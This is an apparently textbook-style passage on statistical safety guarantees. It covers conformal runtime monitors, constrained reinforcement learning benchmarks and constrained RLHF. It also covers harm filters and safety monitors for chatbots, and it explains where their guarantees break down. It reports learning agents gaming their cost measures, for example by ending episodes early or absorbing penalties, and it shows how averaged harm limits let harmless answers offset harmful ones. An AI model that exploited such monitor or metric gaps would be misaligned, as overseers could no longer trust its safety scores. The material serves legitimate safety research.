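|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 | Imitation | 1 | 95 |
| Stay within 2.25 | Barrier function | 0 | 95 |
| Return to within 1.25 | Imitation | 1 | 98 |
| Return to within 1.25 | Barrier function | 2 | 92 |

The 92 in the last row is not evidence against the guarantee, because with so few calibration and test runs, chance alone moves this count by two or three in either direction. The low numbers of false "safe" verdicts don't show that the monitor is useful, because a monitor that never declared a run safe would have none.

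When the monitor withholds its approval, a second version of the method can show the operator which part of the rule is in danger and when. It calculates a separate error limit for each future time step and assumes the worst case within these limits. But it divides the 5% equally among the steps, which leaves 0.025% for each of the F-16's 200 steps. By the rank formula, that requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The F-16 had enough runs, but the car, with only 200 runs, did not. On the F-16, this version also gave no false "safe" verdicts, but it predicted smaller margins than the first version did.

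*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses one cutoff for all steps, so the error rate doesn't have to be divided among them. In each calibration run, the method divides the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs. It keeps only the largest ratio from each calibration run to set the cutoff. A 5% error rate again requires at least 19 calibration runs.

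### When conditions change

A monitor calibrated in a simulator may not keep its 5% error rate on a real machine. Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee to changed conditions, provided that the size of the change has a known upper bound. One measure they use is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If strong wind used to affect 10% of flights and now affects 12%, the distance is at least 2 percentage points.

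The monitor allows for a shift of 2% by using an error rate of 3% instead of the permitted 5%. The table shows the effect with 99 calibration runs. The last column gives the margin, in standard deviations, for normally distributed errors with mean zero.

| Largest shift allowed for | Cutoff | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95th smallest error | 1.64 |
| 2% | 97th smallest error | 1.88 |
| 4% | largest error | 2.33 |
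| 4.5% | none with 99 runs, possible with 199 | 2.58 |
| 5% or more | none with any number of runs | no finite margin |

The method fails at 5% because a shift of that size could introduce a new kind of event that happens in 5% of runs and never occurred during calibration. The prediction error in such an event could be arbitrarily large, so no finite margin covers it.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this on one simulated F-16 flight, adding random noise to its altitude with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The permitted error rate was 20%, and they estimated the shift at 14.2%. The new cutoff met the target, which the original had missed. With 2,000 calibration runs, the cutoff moved from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. For normally distributed errors with mean zero, that makes the margin 87% larger, although the noise had grown by only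 17%. The increase is so large because the method has to cover every change with the same total variation distance, including much worse ones than slightly stronger noise.

Their second test used a simulated robot arm that picks up a small box, carries it past a human inspector at a limited speed and puts it down. In the test runs, the box started 1 cm further along each of two directions than in the calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues estimated that this shifted the distribution of prediction errors by 5.1%. They again permitted an error rate of 20%, so the cutoff had to move only from the 1,201st to the 1,278th smallest of 1,500 errors. With a permitted error rate of 5%, no finite margin would have been enough.

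The same paper describes an adaptive version whose margin depends on how the current run is going. A second predictor estimates the coming error from the observed part of the run, and the calibration uses each error divided by its estimate. Suppose the resulting cutoff is 1.5. A calm flight with an expected error of 0.2 m then needs a margin of 0.3 m, and a turbulent one with an expected error of 0.6 m needs 0.9 m. This avoids unnecessary alarms on calm flights, but the guarantee is still an average over all runs and still requires a limit on the shift.

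That limit is hard to obtain. For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions. An operator with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate the monitor on them and would not need the extra margin. Without such runs, the operator has to guess the limit. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to swarms of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They acknowledge that the size of the shift is often unknown in advance and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. If the true shift is larger than the setting, the stated error rate no longer holds, and the monitor cannot detect this from a single run.

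## A cost budget for a learning robot

A safety filter or a runtime monitor protects a system from outside, but a robot can also learn a safety requirement along with its task. In **reinforcement learning**, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It starts with no list of dangerous actions, so it usually learns that an action is dangerous by trying it.

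*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for robots that learn under a safety limit. A point-like robot, a small car or a four-legged walker has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects are in its way, and their layout changes at the start of every episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step has a cost of 1 if it includes an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

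Safety Gym sets no limit on the cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues limited the average cost to 25 per episode, which lets a robot spend 2.5% of its steps on unsafe interactions. The cost is a crude proxy for harm, since entering the edge of a hazard zone for one step adds as much to it as hitting a moving object.

### Rewards, costs and a limit

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a **constrained Markov decision process**. It consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for each step, and a limit d on the cost. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

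Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

Many methods also discount the future, so a cost t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ times its value. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value. A robot that is unsafe at every step forever then has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which is the maximum.

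### Four kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write the safety limit. Four of them matter most here. Let C be the total cost of an episode and cₜ the cost of step t.

- Expected total cost: the average of C is at most d.
- Chance constraint: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most p.
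- Total cost with certainty: C is at most d in every episode.
- Cost at every step with certainty: cₜ is at most some limit at every step of every episode.

The limits on expected total cost and on probability are bounds, and the two that hold with certainty (with probability 1, or "almost surely" in mathematics) are thresholds. The other three formulations count visits to unsafe states, limit the expected cost of each step, or let a step limit change over time.

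Suppose a robot has no unsafe steps in 90% of episodes and 250 in each of the rest. Its average cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, so it meets Safety Gym's limit exactly. The table compares it with two other robots that have the same average.

| Unsafe steps | Average at most 25 | Any unsafe step in at most 10% of episodes | Never above 25 | No unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | yes | no | yes | no |
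| 250 in one episode in 10, otherwise none | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1,000 in one episode in 40, otherwise none | yes | yes | no | no |

Neither the chance constraint nor the certain total is stricter. The chance constraint rules out a robot that makes a few mistakes in every episode and allows one that occasionally spends a whole episode in a hazard zone, while the certain total does the opposite.

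A limit of 25 on the average cost also limits how many episodes can have a high cost. Because costs are never negative, at most 10% of episodes can have a cost of 250 or more, and at most 2.5% can have a cost of 1,000 or more. But the same argument gives no useful limit on the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step, because the bound it produces is 25/1, or 2,500%.

### From an average to a probability

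A much lower average does limit that probability. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. N is 0 in a clean episode and at least 1 in any other, so

average of N ≥ probability that N is at least 1

If the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, at least 95% of episodes have no unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues prove this by adding up the probabilities of an unsafe state at each step.

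The conversion is safe but can be stricter than necessary, because the average of N equals the probability of a bad episode times the average number of unsafe steps in a bad episode. A robot that drives into a hazard zone rarely leaves after one step. If it typically stays for 50 steps, an average N of 0.05 allows only one bad episode in 1,000, although the owner would have accepted 50 bad episodes in 1,000. The conversion rules out all the policies between those two rates. If the episode ends at the first unsafe step, the conversion rules out no acceptable policies, since N is then never more than 1.

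Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much reward this can cost. Take an episode of n steps and a permitted probability p. The conversion limits the average share of unsafe steps to p/n. Any policy that meets the chance constraint has an average share of at most p, even if all steps of its bad episodes are unsafe. The best reward under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best rewards under these two limits on the share, and the loss is at most

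λp(n − 1)/n

where λ is the extra reward per unit of relaxation at the stricter limit. The proof assumes that the program can represent any policy. It also gives no number in advance, because λ depends on the task and is large when the limit is hard to meet.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that crosses a floor with five obstacles, and tested each trained policy in 500 episodes. When the share of safe episodes was the same, policies trained directly on the probability earned more reward than policies trained on the average.

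Most researchers still limit the average total cost. Cost adds up step by step, as reward does, so the program can estimate and improve both with the same tools. The probability of a clean episode depends on all the steps together, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work on this probability relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

### From a total to a limit at each step

A limit on the total with certainty turns into step limits without any loss. Let the robot start with a budget of 25 and subtract each cost as it occurs:

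b₀ = 25, bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ

The total stays within 25 exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step, so both requirements permit the same policies. If cₜ exceeds the remaining budget at some step, the budget becomes negative and stays negative, because no cost is negative. Otherwise, the budget is still at least 0 at the end. Wachi and colleagues prove this equivalence for discounted costs too, where the remaining budget is also divided by γ after each step.

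The step limit has to depend on how much of its budget the robot has already used. A fixed share of 25/1,000 = 0.025 per step would forbid every unsafe step, since a step costs either 0 or 1. The robot also has to track its remaining budget and plan with it. If the budget reaches zero in the middle of a hazard zone, the robot can't leave without breaking the limit, much like the moving robots that were within their limits but could no longer stop in time.

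The algebra also works for averages. The average cost is within 25 exactly when, at every step, the average cost of that step is at most the average remaining budget. But this doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. For the robot with 250 unsafe steps in a tenth of its episodes, the average remaining budget ends at 0, while each bad episode ends 225 over budget.

Limiting the total in every episode, rather than the average across episodes, permits fewer behaviours. This rules out a robot whose total averages 10 but reaches 26 once in a thousand episodes. If a slipping wheel can cause unsafe steps whatever the robot does, the limit may leave only very cautious policies, or none.

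### A price on cost

**Lagrangian training** replaces the fixed penalty with a price λ that the program adjusts. The robot learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost. After each batch of episodes, the program updates the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − 25), but never below 0

With η = 0.02 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 100 raises the penalty weight by 1.5, a cost of 40 raises it by 0.3, and a cost of 10 lowers it by 0.3. A positive weight stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit. In most tasks, unsafe shortcuts earn extra reward, so the robot uses its whole budget and training drives the average cost toward the limit, with no margin.

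The cost also tends to swing around the limit. The robot needs many episodes to adapt to a new price, and until it has adapted, the price keeps rising. By then it is too high, the robot becomes overcautious, and the price falls again. The PID Lagrangian method reduces these swings by also reacting to the latest excess and to how fast it is changing. (Developers use Lagrangian training for language models as well, to limit harmful answers.)

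Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) show in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark, how strongly the penalty on cost pulls the cost toward the limit. They trained a simulated robot to push a block past hazards, with a cost limit of 25 and 11 settings of the learning program. Across those settings, the reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, while the average cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1.

A designer who wants the true average to stay below 25 can train with a tighter limit of, say, 22, but this lowers reward. Tomilin and colleagues also trained with limits of 15 and 35 and found that, compared with a limit of 25, reward fell much more at 15 than it rose at 35.

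### A proved bound that excludes nothing

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) takes a different approach, often called CPO. At each update it looks for the policy with the most reward among those that are close to the current one and whose predicted cost is within the limit. The prediction uses data from the current policy, so it is slightly wrong for the new one. The method has a proved bound on how far the new policy's discounted cost can exceed the limit:

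√(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured by KL divergence (a standard way to compare probability distributions) and averaged over the states the policy visits. ε is the largest change, across all states, in expected future cost when the new policy chooses one action.

Take δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, so that one choice can matter as much as one unsafe step. The excess is then at most

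√0.02 × 0.99/0.0001 ≈ 1,400

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy. The proved bound guarantees nothing, because even a robot that is unsafe at every step would satisfy it.

The formula has a square because errors build up over time. With γ = 0.99, the robot effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. A small change in each action can take it to quite different places over those 100 steps, and its new choices there can add cost for another 100. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is two million times smaller. *Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges that updates with a full guarantee would be too small to be practical.

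A smaller ε would tighten the proved bound, to 14 at ε = 0.01. But ε is a maximum over all states, including ones the robot has never visited, so nobody can calculate it from the data. The formula also ignores errors in estimating costs from a limited number of episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the method, has the same square in its proved bounds and also ignores estimation errors.

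### What the robots did in 2019 and 2026

Ray and colleagues trained robots on all 18 Safety Gym tasks that have a cost limit. They measured how far the final average cost exceeded the limit of 25, then divided that excess by the excess under PPO, a standard learning method that ignored cost.

| Method | Excess over the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 59.3% | 78.4% |
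| PPO with Lagrangian training | 2.6% | 24% |
| TRPO, a related method, with Lagrangian training | 1.8% | 33.1% |

If PPO ended at a cost of 100, an excess of 59.3% would mean a cost of about 69, and 2.6% would mean about 27. CPO, the method with the proved bound, therefore did far worse than the methods without one. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO.

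Some of the good safety results came from robots that hardly did anything. On the six tasks with the four-legged walker, PPO with Lagrangian training had an excess of 2.1%, but its reward was 0% of plain PPO's.

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25 per episode. Its episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps and its costs follow different rules, so a cost of 25 doesn't mean the same thing in each task. Five of the methods compare as follows on the 24 combinations:

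| Method | Safe | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 of 24 | 1,244.7 |
| PPO with a fixed price of 1 | 12 of 24 | 418.0 |
| PPO with Lagrangian training | 23 of 24 | 25.3 |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian training | 19 of 24 | 26.5 |
| PPOSauté, which tracks the remaining budget | 6 of 24 | 480.5 |

The results with a fixed penalty on cost support Ray and colleagues' objection to penalties, since the same penalty led to costs between 0.4 and 418. PPOSauté can miss the limit because it doesn't stop the robot from exceeding its budget. It replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is used up, and the robot may learn to accept the penalty. With a penalty of −20 instead of −1, PPOSauté's cost on one navigation task fell from 93.6 to 12.2, but its reward also fell, from 34.6 to −11.2.

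Counting safe results is a poor way to judge methods that aim at the limit. PID Lagrangian training failed five times, never by more than 1.5, while PPO's worst failure exceeded the limit by more than 1,200. Tomilin and colleagues define the requirement as a cost of at most 25 but score only costs below 25 as safe. Two of CRPO's results round to 25.0, and both count as unsafe.

Such small differences may be noise, since the benchmark averages the cost over 128 test episodes. For the robot with 250 unsafe steps in a tenth of its episodes, the standard deviation of the cost is 75, so the average has a standard error of about 6.6. The limit is hardest to check for robots with the worst single episodes. Measuring this robot's average to within 1, with 95% confidence, would take about 21,600 episodes, while a robot with exactly 25 unsafe steps every time would need only one.

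### Safety while the robot learns

These results describe robots that have finished training. Mistakes made during training don't matter in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real warehouse makes them around people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark, describes the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Ray and colleagues therefore also report the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. Training the point robot or the car takes 10 million steps, so even at that rate the robot takes 250,000 unsafe steps during training.

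Methods with similar final costs can differ a great deal in how safe they are during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) compares Simmer, a method that tracks the remaining budget, with PID Lagrangian training on Safety Gym tasks. In four of the tasks, both methods ended with average costs between 22.6 and 26. During training, robots using Simmer were unsafe in about 1.8% of steps, and those using PID Lagrangian in 2.3% to 2.6%. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues looked at four methods that all met the limit by the end of training on a task in which a humanoid robot must not walk too fast. Three had exceeded the limit earlier in training, one of them by more than 25 on average over the whole of training.

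Ray and colleagues note that a robot whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes also measuring the longest unbroken stretches of unsafe steps. On one task, a method called SAC-Lag had about twice the cost rate of TRPO with Lagrangian training but did better on the new measure throughout training. The paper also warns that a robot may learn to end episodes early, for example by falling over, which keeps the cost per episode low.

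Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee that covers every training episode. Their program doesn't know exactly how the robot will move, so it draws many random models of the robot's movement that fit what it knows. It then accepts a policy only if the expected cost is within a tightened limit in every one of these models. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be within a small distance ζ of the truth. The tightening covers the remaining difference:

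Δ = ζ√k T²c/σ

where k is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, c the highest cost per step and σ the size of the random disturbances.

The number of steps is squared in the formula for the tightening, as the 100-step horizon is in CPO's proved bound. With four state variables, 1,000 steps, a highest cost of 1 and σ = 0.1, the tightening is 20 million times ζ. Keeping it at 5 would require one of the random models to match the real robot to within 0.00000025 in every situation. Vignola and colleagues concede that the number of models in their proof can be very large, but report that far fewer were enough in practice.

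The proof also requires a starting policy that is safe by some margin under every model initially considered possible, and a known bound on the initial model's error. If these conditions hold, then with a probability the designer chooses (95%, for example), every policy used during training has an expected cost within the budget.

Vignola and colleagues state that this guarantee is about expected cost and that a single run may cost more. The 95% is the chance that all the averages are within the limit, not the share of episodes that are. With a limit of 25, the program could correctly approve a policy that costs 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the other nine, and a training episode runs its policy only once. If the guarantee holds, the expected cost of 100 training episodes is at most 2,500, but one bad episode could account for a tenth of that.

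In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, the method kept its estimated average cost within the limit throughout training. A version that used only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, starting from recorded drives. The cost was the energy lost in collisions and, averaged over three runs, it stayed within the limit in all phases of training. The proof doesn't cover the car experiment, because there the researchers used a group of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the proof.

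## A limit on harmful answers from a language model

Developers can limit a chatbot's harmful answers much as they limit a robot's unsafe steps. A simulator records every step the robot takes in a hazard zone, but no program can look up whether an answer is harmful. Developers therefore train another model to score harm and apply the limit to that score.

Chatbots usually learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers with high rewards. A single preference score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, because the most complete answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained separate models for helpfulness and harm.

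Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers by helpfulness and, separately, by harm. They also labelled each answer, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harm rankings and the labels train a cost model, which is meant to give harmful answers a cost above 0 and harmless ones a cost below 0.

Dai and colleagues first write the requirement as a threshold:

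cost ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for everything a chatbot might write, so they train with a bound instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The limit applies to harm averaged over prompts and answers, and a positive d tightens it. Lagrangian training adjusts how heavily harm is penalized, as it does for robots.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, through three rounds of this training. The share of its answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the new answers more helpful. They also tried seven fixed penalty weights for harm, between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harm as well as the adjustable weight.

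### How harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose a chatbot answers two prompts, and the first answer has a cost of −10 and the second a cost of 5. The second answer is harmful, but the average cost is −2.5, so the chatbot meets the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and calls the problem "safety compensation". If every harmless answer has a cost of −10 and every harmful one a cost of 5, up to two thirds of the answers can be harmful without the average rising above 0. Setting d = 5 tightens the limit to −5 and reduces this share to one third.

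Safety Gym's robots can't compensate in this way because no step has a negative cost, so the limit on their average cost also limits how many episodes can have a very high cost. When costs can be negative, a limit on the average doesn't limit how many answers are harmful.

Peng and colleagues showed this with a chatbot whose average cost was already below 0 although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer. Their method, which replaces each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging, reduced the number of harmful answers. In the example with two prompts, the costs become 0 and 5 and the average is 2.5, so the harmless answer no longer offsets the harmful one. An average of nonnegative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0, so requiring this average to be 0 restores the original threshold.

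A rectified average slightly above 0 still limits how many answers can have a high cost. If it is 0.1, at most 2% of answers can have a cost of 5 or more, though any number could have a cost just above 0.

During training, harmless answers are scored only on helpfulness, while harmful answers also incur a penalty. The penalty's weight grows as long as harmful answers keep appearing, and it never shrinks. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap the weight and train on samples of prompts, so the finished chatbot comes with no guarantee. The table shows its results on test prompts, with the change in helpfulness measured by the reward model.

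| Chatbot and training | Average cost | Answers with cost at most 0 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama chatbot's average harm score (its "cost") was far below the limit, yet almost a quarter of its answers were harmful by the same score. Rectified training left fewer harmful answers without making the chatbot less helpful than the starting model, though it may sacrifice some helpfulness that a chatbot could otherwise gain. Another method, SACPO, raised Llama's helpfulness by 2.90, but the chatbot's average harm score was 4.12 and only 53.7% of its answers were harmless.

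*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends the limit on the average, arguing that a limit on each answer would make training brittle because training would have to keep adjusting to the single worst answer. It applies the same max function after averaging, so the chatbot in the two-prompt example would receive no penalty. The objection to a limit on each answer is weaker against Peng and colleagues' method, which averages the violations instead of using only the largest.

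*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of a chatbot's harm scores. For every harm score, the chatbot's answers may exceed that score no more often than a reference model's do. Very harmless answers then can't make up for very harmful ones, but a less safe reference model makes the limit looser.

### Accepting a chatbot only if it passes a test

Neither Safe RLHF nor rectified training checks at the end whether the chatbot meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check:

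1. Set some prompts aside.
2. Train on the others under a tightened limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. Let the chatbot answer the prompts from step 1 and calculate an upper confidence limit for its average cost. Accept the chatbot if this is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For m test prompts, the upper confidence limit is

observed average + t × (standard deviation)/√m

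where t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, a chatbot needs an observed average of −0.2 or lower to pass a test with 4,000 prompts and a limit of 0. With 100 prompts it needs −1.3.

The procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a chatbot whose true average harm score is over the limit. But the limit applies to an average, so a chatbot can pass with many harmful answers if its other answers are harmless enough. The proof also assumes that the observed average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large tests unless a few rare answers have extreme scores. A test with 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

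A cost of 0 also means less here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the safety labels. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged, so this training does not fix the border between harmless and harmful answers at 0.

In 30 runs with a small model, a limit of 0 and 90% confidence, the procedure never returned a chatbot that broke the limit. By the rule of three, 30 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, which is the most the procedure's guarantee allows. Every chatbot passed the test, however, so these runs don't show whether the test would catch a bad one. Chittepu and colleagues also trained a larger model once for each of five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new procedure met all five.

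The stricter training didn't make the answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two chatbots' answers to 100 prompts and rated the new chatbot's answer more helpful than the Safe RLHF chatbot's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. The drawbacks are that some prompts can't be used for training and that the developer may end up with no approved chatbot.

### Choosing a filter's cutoff

A developer can also limit harm without retraining the chatbot. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this by weighing helpfulness against harm while the chatbot writes. A simpler method is a filter that scores each finished answer for harm and blocks any that score above a cutoff. A lower cutoff blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

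Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose the cutoff from calibration data. Take n answers that people have labelled harmful, and call each one that the filter lets through a miss. To keep the miss rate at or below α, choose the highest cutoff for which

(n/(n + 1)) × observed miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With k misses, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). For α = 1% and 999 examples, k can be at most 9, because 10/1,000 is exactly 1%. With 99 examples, the filter can't miss any. With fewer than 99, the left side is more than 1% even with no misses, so no cutoff satisfies the inequality. The method then uses its strictest setting, which for a filter means blocking everything.

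The extra 1 in the formula counts the next harmful answer as a miss in advance. With 999 examples, the rule ensures that at most 10 of the 1,000 answers are misses, even if the new answer is a miss. By the same argument as for the monitor that predicts whole runs, the new answer's chance of being a miss is at most 1%. The cutoff chosen without the new answer is never looser than the one that all 1,000 would allow, so the argument still holds when nobody knows the new answer's label.

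Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the monitor's rule from yes-or-no misses to partial losses, such as the share of an answer's harmful sentences that a filter fails to remove. The extension requires that a stricter cutoff never increase the loss. A filter that replaces each blocked answer with a newly written one can break this condition, because a stricter cutoff might block a harmless answer and let through a harmful replacement. Without the condition, the loss can be close to its maximum whatever α is.

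The same rule can limit false alarms if the calibration data consist of harmless answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it this way to whole conversations. One or more alarms in a harmless conversation count as a single error, so the method doesn't need to divide the error rate among the turns. False alarms stayed within the limit in the paper's tests on harmful content, but the share of harmful conversations caught depended on the scoring model. That share stayed below 80% on one dataset with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and was close to 100% on another with a classifier trained for that dataset.

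When scores are coarse, a filter has to miss more bad emails to stay within a limit on false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for phishing and spam emails, with a limit of 1% on false alarms and 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, a cutoff tuned in the ordinary way gave 4.0% false alarms and caught 93.8% of the bad emails. The conformal cutoff gave 0.8% false alarms and caught 87.5%.

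GPT-4o gave the emails only ten different scores. No cutoff can separate emails with the same score, so the conformal filter had to use a cutoff that gave only 0.1% false alarms. It caught 56.4% of the bad emails, compared with 88.7% for the tuned cutoff. Averaging three randomly varied scores for each email produced 105 different values, and the filter then caught 73.2% of the bad emails with 0.5% false alarms.

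### A promise for the calibration set in hand

Like the monitor's error rate, the filter's 1% is an average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 999 examples, 9 misses and no tied scores, about 46% of calibration sets lead to a cutoff with a true miss rate above 1%. For one set in 20, the true rate is above roughly 1.6%. An operator has only one set and can't tell whether the true miss rate of its cutoff is above 1%.

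*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) introduces a stronger version, which compares an upper confidence limit for the miss rate with α. At 95% confidence, at most one calibration set in 20 gives a cutoff whose miss rate exceeds α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this guarantee fails only if the operator happens to draw a bad calibration set.

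The table shows how many misses each version allows for α = 1%, with an exact binomial confidence limit in the last column.

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed, on average over sets | Misses allowed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98 or fewer | no cutoff | no cutoff |
| 99 | 0 | no cutoff |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 83 |

The stronger promise needs at least 299 examples, about the number of clean shifts the warehouse robot needed for its 1% limit. It also requires a stricter cutoff, but the gap between the two cutoffs shrinks as the calibration set grows. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the stronger promise when a single violation is serious and there are enough examples.

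### Letting users set the chance of a violation

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the maximum permitted probability of a violation. In its chatbot experiment, a small language model (OPT-1.3B) writes 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and a classifier labels each one harmless or harmful. The system uses test data to estimate how likely an answer with each label is to be harmful. It then returns a candidate within the user's limit, or a standard refusal if there is none.

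Suppose 20% of candidates are harmful, and the classifier labels 2% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones "harmless". By Bayes' rule, an answer with this label is harmful with probability

(0.02 × 0.2)/(0.02 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.55%

so the system can use it under a limit of 1%. If half of all candidates are harmful, the probability rises to about 2.2%, and the system has to refuse. The user supplies the starting figure of 20% or 50%, and the guarantee depends on it.

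The classifier also learns from the test data, so its measured error rates would be too low without a correction. Kim and colleagues therefore count a test answer as an error if any classifier output within a distance ξ of the real one would be an error. This is another form of tightening. Their proof requires ξ to be large enough, which depends on how quickly the classifier's output can change and how well the test data cover the possible prompts. In the chatbot experiment, they set ξ to 200,000 divided by the number of test examples.

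The rate of harmful answers stayed below every limit tested. The system was up to three times as safe as earlier methods at similar helpfulness. However, Safe RLHF's cost model labeled the test data, so the guarantee applies to that model's labels rather than to human judgments.

Kim and colleagues also prove a law that relates safety to the amount of test data. If α now limits both the rate of harmful answers that the system accepts and the rate of harmless ones that it rejects, the expected number N of test examples it needs satisfies

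N ≤ Aα^(−n)

where A is a constant and n is the number of values that describe the input. Halving both error rates multiplies this limit by 2 if n is 1, by 1,024 if n is 10 and by about 10³⁰ if n is 100. A chatbot's prompt usually takes far more than 100 values to describe, so the formula is no help in deciding how many examples to collect. The chatbot's results did improve with more test data, but the law doesn't predict by how much.

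In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found by experiment that model size and the number of training labels predict the error of a safety probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels each. The lowest error a probe can reach, for example, falls as a power of the model's size. This helps a developer decide how many labels to buy, but the error measures only how well a probe ranks harmful examples above harmless ones, so a filter still needs a calibrated cutoff.

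### When the harm score is wrong

A limit on the cost model's score limits harmful answers only as well as the score measures harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched the crowdworkers' safety labels in 85.83% of cases, but the crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time.

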